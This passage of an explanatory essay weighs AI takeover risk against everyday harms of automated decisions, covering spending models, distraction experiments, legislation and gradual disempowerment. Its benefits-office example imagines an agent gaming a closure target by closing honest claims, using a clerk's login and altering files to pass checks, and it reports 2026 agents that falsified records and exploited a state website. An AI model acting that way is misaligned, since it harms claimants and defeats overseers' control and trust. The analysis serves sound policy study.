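Price's rule also invites a well-known objection called Pascal's mugging. If vast harms count however unlikely they are, anyone can demand our money by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are nowhere near tiny. That answers the objection for the danger itself, but any one project may still change the probability by only a minute amount. Critics worry about the reasoning, set out in Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, that even a tiny reduction in the probability could have a very high expected value because the stakes are so large.

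How much is at stake depends on whose lives we count. If we include a possible future population of a thousand trillion, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion is worth 1,000 expected lives, and an invented number could outweigh the harm from any benefits scandal. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the same cut is worth less than a hundredth of one life. Leaving out future generations therefore removes most of the force of Pascal's mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous loss should outweigh everything else.

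Critics can still object that the money will probably achieve nothing. In the one-in-a-million example, the chance that it makes no difference to whether everyone dies is 999,999 in a million. Much medical research also leads nowhere, but the researchers eventually find out. People working to prevent AI takeover can get some of the same feedback if they choose problems with measurable results, such as how often an agent goes beyond its permitted target in a test.

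### How much should we spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tried to answer this question with the methods that American regulators use for road safety and pollution. He points out that during the Covid pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent, and that many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

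His model has one moment of danger, ten years from now, when AI either kills everyone or doesn't. He assumes that:

- with no spending, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent;
- unlimited spending could remove half of that risk;
- spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 a year for each American. This amount changes a good deal with the assumptions.

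| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Danger comes in 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them.

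Spending nothing is best when this product is below 1:

(share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove) × (years until the danger) × (value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, in years of GDP)

With his main assumptions, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The last number is proportional to the risk, so by this approximate rule the product drops below 1 when the chance of extinction over the decade is less than about a third of 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the AI experts' 3 per cent comes to almost 0.4 per cent a decade, just above that threshold, while the trained forecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to about 0.05 per cent a decade, far below it.

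The zero shouldn't be taken too literally. In the model, the first billion dollars buys hardly any more safety than the tenth, whereas real safety work could start with cheap and obvious steps, such as properly isolating the computers on which developers test their agents. The large figures shouldn't be taken too literally either, because Jones has no data on how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, and the model doesn't account for whether there are enough competent people to spend trillions of dollars on. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. The result is much more useful as an argument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify a lot of spending on AI risk than as a budget.

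Counting only people now alive can also favour taking the risk. Slides by Jones (2025) summarise an earlier model in which AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who value every doubling of their consumption equally would accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. People who value extra consumption less as they get richer, to a greater degree than the first group, would accept 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept about 25 per cent, because it makes little difference to them whether they die of cancer or of AI. This calculation leaves out their unborn descendants, who would not benefit from medical advances if AI killed everyone.

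Leaving out future generations somewhat weakens the argument for caution. The lead-time calculation doesn't change, because it depends only on whether a defence will be ready. The case for some spending also holds if either the risk over the next decade isn't far below 1 per cent or the first steps are cheap. But the claim that preventing extinction should come before everything else fails, because it depends on counting the enormous number of people who might live later.

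### People who have already been wronged

Some critics reject this way of comparing harms. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, associates such impartial calculation with a "narrow view of human reason" and thinks that talk of superintelligence helps people avoid democratic questions. A case from Michigan supports the complaint. The state took money from people it had falsely accused of fraud. It would have had to return that money even if giving it to AI safety researchers would have prevented more expected deaths, because it belonged to the people accused.

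A sum of expected losses leaves out who is responsible for each harm. The people Michigan wrongly accused had a claim against the state for refunds, compensation and an end to the faulty decisions. That claim doesn't settle how a research council should divide a new grant between auditing benefit systems and studying AI agents, because neither the next people to receive a false debt nor the possible victims of a takeover have been wronged yet.

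Thinking in terms of claims supports both causes, too. People alive today can reasonably object to a company that exposes them to a risk of death without asking, even if the risk is small and the company expects to do a lot of good. This approach also suggests that benefit agencies should pay to correct their own false flags and AI developers should pay to control their own agents. If they do, much of the work on the two problems won't have to be funded from the same budget.

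## Does concern about takeover draw attention from everyday harms?

AI takeover and the harms of automated decisions could compete for public concern, research grants and lawmakers' time, even if benefit agencies and AI developers each pay to fix their own systems. Critics have said for at least a decade that they do. Baum (2016) quotes the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The House of Lords later said that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract British policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

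The claim is that more concern about takeover causes people to devote less concern, money or legislation to present harms than they otherwise would. Counting news stories before and after can't settle this. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories a year on faulty benefit decisions, and 120 in the year when takeover becomes big news. The claim could still be true if they would have run 150 without the takeover news. A fall to 80 wouldn't prove it either, since reporters might have moved to covering a war.

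The claim that concern about takeover draws attention from everyday harms also needs separate evidence for public opinion, research funding and law. Voters can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a parliament with little time may pass a bill on only one of them.

### What headlines do to opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments to test whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's everyday harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

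In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or politics wouldn't affect the answers.

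Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened, though only those in the June experiment answered all three kinds of question. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Question about present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
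|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (scale of 1 to 5) | Up 0.18 in February | Up 0.12, could be chance |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 in May, could be chance | Up 0.07, could be chance |
| How much would they matter? (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 in May, borderline | Up 0.11, could be chance |

The headlines about existential catastrophe did raise ratings of AI's ability to cause one, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, people in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them. They thought the two kinds of harm would be about equally serious if they happened.

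The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only result that supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for the number of tests, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. (A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.) The June experiment, which they ran partly to check the earlier results, found a small rise instead. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the June effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely, but a slight one remains possible.

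This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss biased software, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. The participants read five headlines once, while repeated coverage could gradually change which problem comes to mind first or which campaign people join. People can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, but they have to choose between them when they give money or vote.

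Another problem is that the control group read no headlines, so the experiment did not test what happens when a takeover story takes another story's place on the front page. To test this, researchers would have to give people newspapers with different mixes of stories for several months and then see what they knew and cared about.

Opinion has probably also moved since 2024. By autumn 2026, 64 per cent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to a figure from the data scientist David Shor quoted in The Nation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the finding about individuals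 but points out that it doesn't show what happens to funding, regulation and the political agenda.

### How the distraction is supposed to work

The 2026 essays offer several explanations but little measurement. In February, Griffin's *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* called doom warnings a marketing tactic that helps companies ask for more money and looser rules. The investor David Sacks, quoted in The Nation, shares Ng's suspicion that companies use fear to get rules against their competitors, and applies it to Anthropic. Griffin and Sacks could both be right about different companies, but Griffin's explanation predicts looser laws and Sacks's predicts stricter ones.

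Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* is more concerned that interviewers defer to people inside the industry and treat outside critics as token sceptics. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that debates over machine consciousness and corporate motives have overshadowed careful study of the risk itself, including how governments and criminals could misuse AI. Better reporting would answer both complaints, and might well include more careful coverage of takeover.

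*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contends that no evidence yet supports the case for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, and that governments should therefore put demonstrable harms first. Someone could accept that priority and still think that fear of takeover draws no attention away from those harms.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the distraction argument into explicit premises. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

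- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies frame public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

A further premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of an AI takeover has increased funding for AI or given technology executives more influence over policy. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth and could also explain the fear of a takeover. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, usually while playing down risks, so technology executives probably owe their influence to money and position.

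Their reply about how companies frame the debate is less convincing. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate pictures from its Gemini system "unacceptable" and that the company took the feature offline. But one apology after a public embarrassment is little evidence of what companies discuss when they have a choice.

They also doubt that the four effects would cause much distraction, because worry about one danger from AI can spread to others. But they accept that there could be trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he isn't a neutral judge. The paper does show that critics haven't established that concern about takeover causes distraction,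 but it doesn't rule it out.

### Who pays for work on present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Grunewald of grants to groups working on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after wide news coverage of extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

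These grants are evidence against a sudden loss of interest. But the foundations may have begun considering them before the warnings, and ChatGPT had raised interest in every aspect of AI, so the foundations might have given even more without the warnings. A few campaign groups also aren't representative of universities and government research councils.

Grunewald tried to account for the general rise in interest by comparing Google searches on different topics while controlling for searches about AI. More interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League. For most topics he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. He admitted that the method was weak, since other events could have changed interest in several topics at once. His review is also three years old, so it doesn't cover what funders did after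 the agent incidents of 2026.

Concern about takeover may divert money more easily than it diverts researchers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, explain that the two research communities grew out of different disciplines. Work on present harms draws on studies of fairness and of technology in society, while work on takeover has roots in control theory. A sociologist who studies benefit offices is unlikely to retrain because takeover is in the news. Students haven't yet committed to a field, and Bristow and colleagues report a complaint that the takeover side has been better at recruiting them. They also note that some people on that side dispute that there is any imbalance in resources.

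### Laws for the worst case and laws for the usual one

American lawmakers are still writing bills about everyday harms. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The subjects included deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. In September 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, California's legislature sent the governor thirty more bills, mostly on specific uses of AI. They included limits on how employers monitor staff with AI and a register of AI auditors, according to the newsletter *A Look At The Facts*.

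The number of bills doesn't show how much protection they give. According to MacCleery's *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026), Colorado passed a broad law on automated decisions, but by March 2026 legislators had removed its most important duties after more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked against it. In July the European Union postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Meanwhile, the agent incidents prompted a series of proposals in Washington about dangerous AI, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

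The table asks whether each measure would help a claimant whom the imaginary benefits office had wrongly flagged.

| Measure | Main duty or power | Stage | Help for the claimant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Audits of AI developers, and power to suspend development that poses "imminent catastrophic risk" | Bill, July 2026 | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut advanced systems down | Bill, July 2026 | No |
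| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced in September 2026 | Only if an agent made the decision |
| Colorado's AI Act, as first passed | Duty of care, impact assessments and a ban on algorithmic discrimination | Cut back by March 2026 | Probably |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Safeguards for uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Probably, once they apply |

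New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq. Its focus could suggest that lawmakers are protecting people from catastrophe but not from harmful automated decisions about their benefits.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. Colorado's legislators acted months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the EU's delay was already law before September's warnings of extinction. People feared takeover before those events, so that fear could still have had some influence. But industry lobbying is a better explanation, because it weakened laws about catastrophic risk too. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions under pressure from technology companies. The law then failed to cover the attack by OpenAI's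 agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If fear of takeover had won protections at the expense of benefit claimants, California should at least have a strong law against rogue AI.

In one documented case, opponents of a bill on extreme harms appealed to present ones. In 2024 members of Congress lobbied against SB 1047, an earlier California bill on the largest AI models. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called their argument "bad-faith whataboutism", as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports. To the complaint that the bill ignored more immediate risks, The Nation (2024) replied that California had introduced over 50 AI bills that year, many of them about those risks. It compared the complaint to rejecting a wildfire bill because it doesn't deal with floods. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought it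 overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models.

Events in Congress don't show that concern about takeover drew attention from everyday harms either. In April 2026, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* judged that the AI bill most likely to pass was the GUARD Act, which would keep companion chatbots away from children. The autumn's alarm brought bills on catastrophe to the front, but the House had only one week left before its election break. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* concedes that the panic "yielded little legislative action", though hearings and staff time may still have gone to takeover.

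Some politicians and officials worked on both problems at once. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that on 7 October, one House Democrat published a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers, and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a plan for catastrophic risks. In Britain, at the height of September's debate about extinction, the medicines regulator called for better rules on AI that takes notes for doctors or reads scans (UnHerd, 2026). Arvind Narayanan, who once accepted the argument that concern about takeover distracts from everyday harms, has said that he was wrong and that campaigners on the two kinds of risk have often benefited from each other's work.

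Public concern also doesn't automatically lead to laws. In a Gallup poll from October 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Yet federal policy has since mostly removed barriers for the industry, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. A lack of public attention is therefore probably not the main obstacle to regulation.

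The wording of a federal law could still draw attention away from everyday harms. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports that a draft bill backed by Anthropic would have regulators step in only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Michigan refunded about $21 million to people its computer had falsely accused, so a similar scandal would fall far below that threshold. Zeteo treats the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people, but that reading is unfair as long as other laws still cover smaller harms.

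But those other laws may not survive. In March the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws and shield developers from liability, and MacCleery warns that this could weaken state protections in insurance, housing and finance. If Congress accepted that in exchange for a law on catastrophic risk, people would lose everyday protections. So far, the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 fit coincidence better than the idea that concern about takeover draws attention from everyday harms, but such a bargain would change that.

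### Measures that serve both

Baum argued in 2016 that people can start on measures that reduce both dangers without first deciding which is worse. He wanted AI researchers to value benefit to society above technical achievement for its own sake, and to do more work on avoiding harmful side effects. His examples were a military drone that kills civilians along with its targets, and a future superintelligence that attacks people while pursuing a goal on the stock market. The two cases share a problem, but a method that works on a drone might fail on a system clever enough to work around it.

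Baum's third proposal, to build up governments' own expertise, has held up best. He pointed out that high private salaries keep AI experts out of public service. Without such experts, a government can't properly check a supplier's benefits software or an AI developer's safety claims. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds similar overlap in research, since safety and ethics researchers both want to understand how opaque models work and find reliable ways for people to supervise complex systems.

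Audits for both dangers could rely on some of the same legal arrangements. Independent inspectors need a right to see the system, protection from the company that pays them and someone with the power to act on what they find. The Frontier Act would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and a state could license organisations to assess benefits software. The tests would be different, however. Someone who knows how to check whether an agent can escape from a test environment doesn't necessarily know how to count the honest households that a fraud model flags.

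Incident reports would help with both everyday harms and takeover risk if the reporting threshold were low enough. One mistaken debt notice looks like a clerical error, but 500 reports of the same error point to a faulty rule. Similarly, an AI agent that briefly gets round a restriction may do no damage but still reveal a weakness that a more capable agent could exploit. A law that requires reports only after a catastrophe would miss both kinds of incident.

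Liability works better for everyday harms than it would for a takeover. A claimant with a false debt can show a loss, name the agency responsible and ask a court for money. After a successful takeover there might be no courts, and no company could pay for the damage. The threat of lawsuits can still make developers more careful about smaller accidents, such as an agent breaking into another firm's computers, and that care might help prevent larger ones. But a law that lets people sue only a model's developer would do little for someone harmed by a public agency that used a sound model badly.

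Efforts to prevent a takeover and efforts to prevent everyday harms compete most directly over whom the rules cover. Rules that apply only to the largest models or richest companies are cheap to enforce and cover the systems most likely to escape control, but they would have missed Robodebt, which needed only simple arithmetic. Rules for every automated decision would cover systems like Robodebt, but could spread a small team of inspectors across thousands of ordinary programs. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) accepts that laws for a few leading companies "may be necessary today", but calls them incomplete and recommends a new expert agency with wider duties.

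*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes two laws, one on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and one on algorithmic decision tools and harm to consumers. With separate laws, Congress could avoid setting a single threshold that suits neither problem, and a dispute over superintelligence wouldn't have to delay protection for people refused a loan. Congress would still have to find time for both, and the agencies enforcing them would compete for many of the same staff.

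## Can handing over routine decisions lead to a loss of control?

Separate laws for automated decisions and AI takeover make most sense if the two dangers are separate, but some researchers think the first could lead to the second. On their account, organisations hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until people can no longer regain control of those decisions. This process doesn't require an AI system to escape from a laboratory or seek power.

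The argument has five steps:

1. An organisation automates a decision because the machine is cheaper or more accurate, and on the evidence it has, this is sensible.
2. Its staff stop making the decision themselves and gradually lose the skill to tell when the machine is wrong.
3. Managers judge the machine by numbers they can easily collect, such as claims closed per week, and begin to pursue those numbers for their own sake.
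4. Organisations that keep people involved are slower and more expensive, so they give in or lose out to competitors.
5. Going back becomes very costly, because the trained staff have left and other systems now depend on the machine.

Good evidence supports the first step, since statistical models often predict at least as well as the people they replace. That makes the argument awkward for anyone who thinks society automates too little. If staff must justify every departure from a good model, they will make fewer judgments of their own and may be out of practice when the model goes wrong. Recht warns that formulas become outdated as populations change, which suggests that many models will eventually go wrong.

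The fifth step matters most for takeover, because control that people can take back isn't lasting. A country that lets software decide every benefit claim hasn't lost control if voters can end the arrangement. If they want to end it and can't, the software has gained lasting control over part of their lives without seizing it.

### Different routes to different disasters

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting "what we can measure", and thought this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He doubted that disaster would come from a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise.

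Suppose a benefits agency wants to pay everyone the right amount, but counts only how many claims it closes. While clerks do the work, the count is a fair guide because they usually close claims by settling them. A system that searches widely for ways to raise the count may find ways to close claims without settling them. The better it searches, the less the count reflects what the agency wanted. In the second part of Christiano's story, training also produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and can end in sudden breakdown. This is much closer to the takeover other people fear.

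*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the first part is likely enough to worry about. The story depends on the gap between how well easily measured goals and other goals are pursued being much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. METR's recent tests give this some support, since AI models did much worse at tasks that call for judgment. But organisations chased bad targets long before machine learning, and people often noticed and changed them.

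Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that existing AI is a risk factor, meaning something that may not cause a catastrophe directly but makes one more likely or makes people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to build and use more destructive weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI is a risk factor partly because it changes who has power over whom. Facial recognition and predictive policing give governments more power over citizens. Rivalry over AI could also make governments less willing to cooperate on other dangers.

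Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also think governments now struggle to control the largest technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, so the episode shows that the companies had strong bargaining power, not that the government had lost control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately say little about how AI might reduce other dangers, so their argument can't show that AI increases the total danger.

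In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the familiar kind of catastrophe decisive, because a single abrupt event ends or permanently cripples civilisation. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost trust gradually weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. Her account gives people who work on everyday harms and people who fear extinction a reason to care about the same events. But she leaves open how much weakening is too much. Without a threshold, it is hard to say what evidence would count against her hypothesis, because a society that looks healthy might still be slowly weakening.

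*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing takeover by routine delegation. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people to function. Consumer spending is around 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, so an economy that neglected people would soon run short of customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's soldiers can refuse an order.

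If AI did most of that work, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people, and strikes would lose most of their force. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Fixing one problem may also cause another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everybody an income, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. They might get richer while deciding less and less, so economic growth figures wouldn't reveal the problem.

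Only two of the four accounts, Christiano's and the one by Kulveit's group, describe a future in which AI systems could keep control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's ends in some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, and Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse. Evidence that AI is damaging democracy would therefore support Kasirzadeh's account without making takeover much more likely.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This criticism applies especially to Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society whose markets and institutions are failing might be unable to keep building chip factories and power stations. It applies less to the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy thrives.

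The gradual route would also need different defences. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many AI systems, with no single agent or event causing it. Testing each system before release would therefore miss much of the danger. Most of the protection would have to come after release, from managing how society uses AI and making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

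### Do people lose the skill to check?

The best-known evidence for the second step comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors measure their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen, and it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

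Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The margin of error puts the fall between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was also looking for growths.

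But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme midway through the study, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, which could make a large difference to what they found. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

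The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. In the same three months, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the earlier 28.4 per cent. The software is supposed to raise detection, so a change in the patients or the pace of work could have lowered detection both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors' own detection had declined so far that the software only partly made up for it. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could itself be chance.

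A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. This is a rougher measure than counting those that found adenomas, because it doesn't require a laboratory test.

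| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, once they had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the software. They also seemed to find more afterwards, but that gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Among the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 per cent rise. The fall in the Polish study was 31 per cent, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

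Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days when they were tested without it, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose some sharpness while AI is in use and recover it afterwards. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it, and three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each in the final phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence of lost skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* compares that study with the Norwegian trial and calls the evidence inconsistent.

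Neither study tested whether doctors could spot the software's mistakes, the skill the gradual route depends on. Both followed doctors who had learned the job before they had the software. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people who never learn it. If firms and students expect a machine to take over a kind of work, they may stop paying for the training years before the machine is ready. An occupation could then lose a skill even if no individual got worse at it.

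### From a score to an agent

The imaginary benefits office, with its 10,000 claims a year, can show how the risks change as a system gains the ability to act. If a clerk takes 45 minutes to decide a claim and works 1,500 hours a year, the office needs five clerks. It then automates the work in stages.

| Stage | What the system does | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Gives each claim a number | Clerks accept a wrong number |
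| Automatic rule | Stops payment when the number is high | Errors do harm before anyone looks |
| Language model | Reads the file and drafts a decision for a clerk to approve | Convincing prose contains invented or misread facts |
| Agent | Opens accounts, writes to claimants and changes records | It takes steps that nobody planned or authorised |
| Linked agents | Deals with agents at banks, employers and other departments | Errors spread, and stopping one system disrupts the rest |

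A fixed scoring formula can only produce a score. It can't ask for a password, send a message or behave differently when someone is checking it. An auditor can run all of last year's claims through it and see every answer it would have given. The formula can still do great harm if the office connects it to people's payments, as in the second stage, but people made that connection and can find and remove it.

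At the language-model stage, the office keeps one clerk to approve the drafts, which leaves nine minutes for each claim instead of 45. If 98 per cent of the drafts are right, a clerk who approves every one unread will also be right 98 per cent of the time. A manager who looks only at that figure will think the checking works, even though 200 wrong decisions a year go through. These conditions encourage automation bias, because careful reading takes time and hardly ever changes the answer.

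The next system is an agent, and the managers tell it to settle 95 per cent of claims within ten days. It might do this by working quickly, but it might also ask difficult claimants for one more document, set a short deadline and close the file when they don't reply. The office would meet its target, but claimants who were ill, had moved house or couldn't read the letter would lose money. People designed Michigan's MiDAS system to treat silence that way, but an agent could start using the same method without being told to, because it helps meet the target.

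The agent could also use a clerk's login to get records faster, or alter the file so that it passes a supervisor's check. These examples are hypothetical, but some of the agents in the 2026 incidents falsified records or used a flaw in a state website to get data. Running last year's files through an agent is a poor test for such behaviour, because the agent's next step depends on how claimants and other systems respond. The office would need to record every action the agent takes, limit which accounts it can access and have a person approve any step that cuts someone's income.

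An agent could also do the job better than a formula. Robodebt averaged people's income, but an agent with permission to write to employers could ask for the payslips.

Suppose the managers discover that their agent has been closing honest claims. They can cancel its passwords that afternoon, and nothing in the example suggests it would resist. But the one remaining clerk can decide only 2,000 claims a year, so if hiring and training four more takes a year, 8,000 claims will go undecided. The managers may reasonably conclude that a faulty agent is better than no payments at all, and leave it running while they look for a repair. They have lost much of their control without any AI trying to take it. If they had kept three practised clerks, the backlog would have been 4,000, still bad but perhaps small enough to make switching the agent off the better choice.

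### Can people take the decisions back?

Institutions have often reversed the automation of routine decisions, as with Robodebt and MiDAS. They can also do so quietly and easily. Zhou reports that her own unit at Stanford tried software like the Polish centres' for three months, saw no clear difference in detection and stopped using it. Her colleagues could do without it because they still knew how to work unaided.

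The benefit systems were harder to stop, and people outside the agencies did much of the work of stopping them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such outside checks to weaken too, as judges rely on AI to interpret the law and voters rely on it for their news. So far, though, courts have ruled against automated systems and awarded money to the people they harmed, and voters still remove governments in elections.

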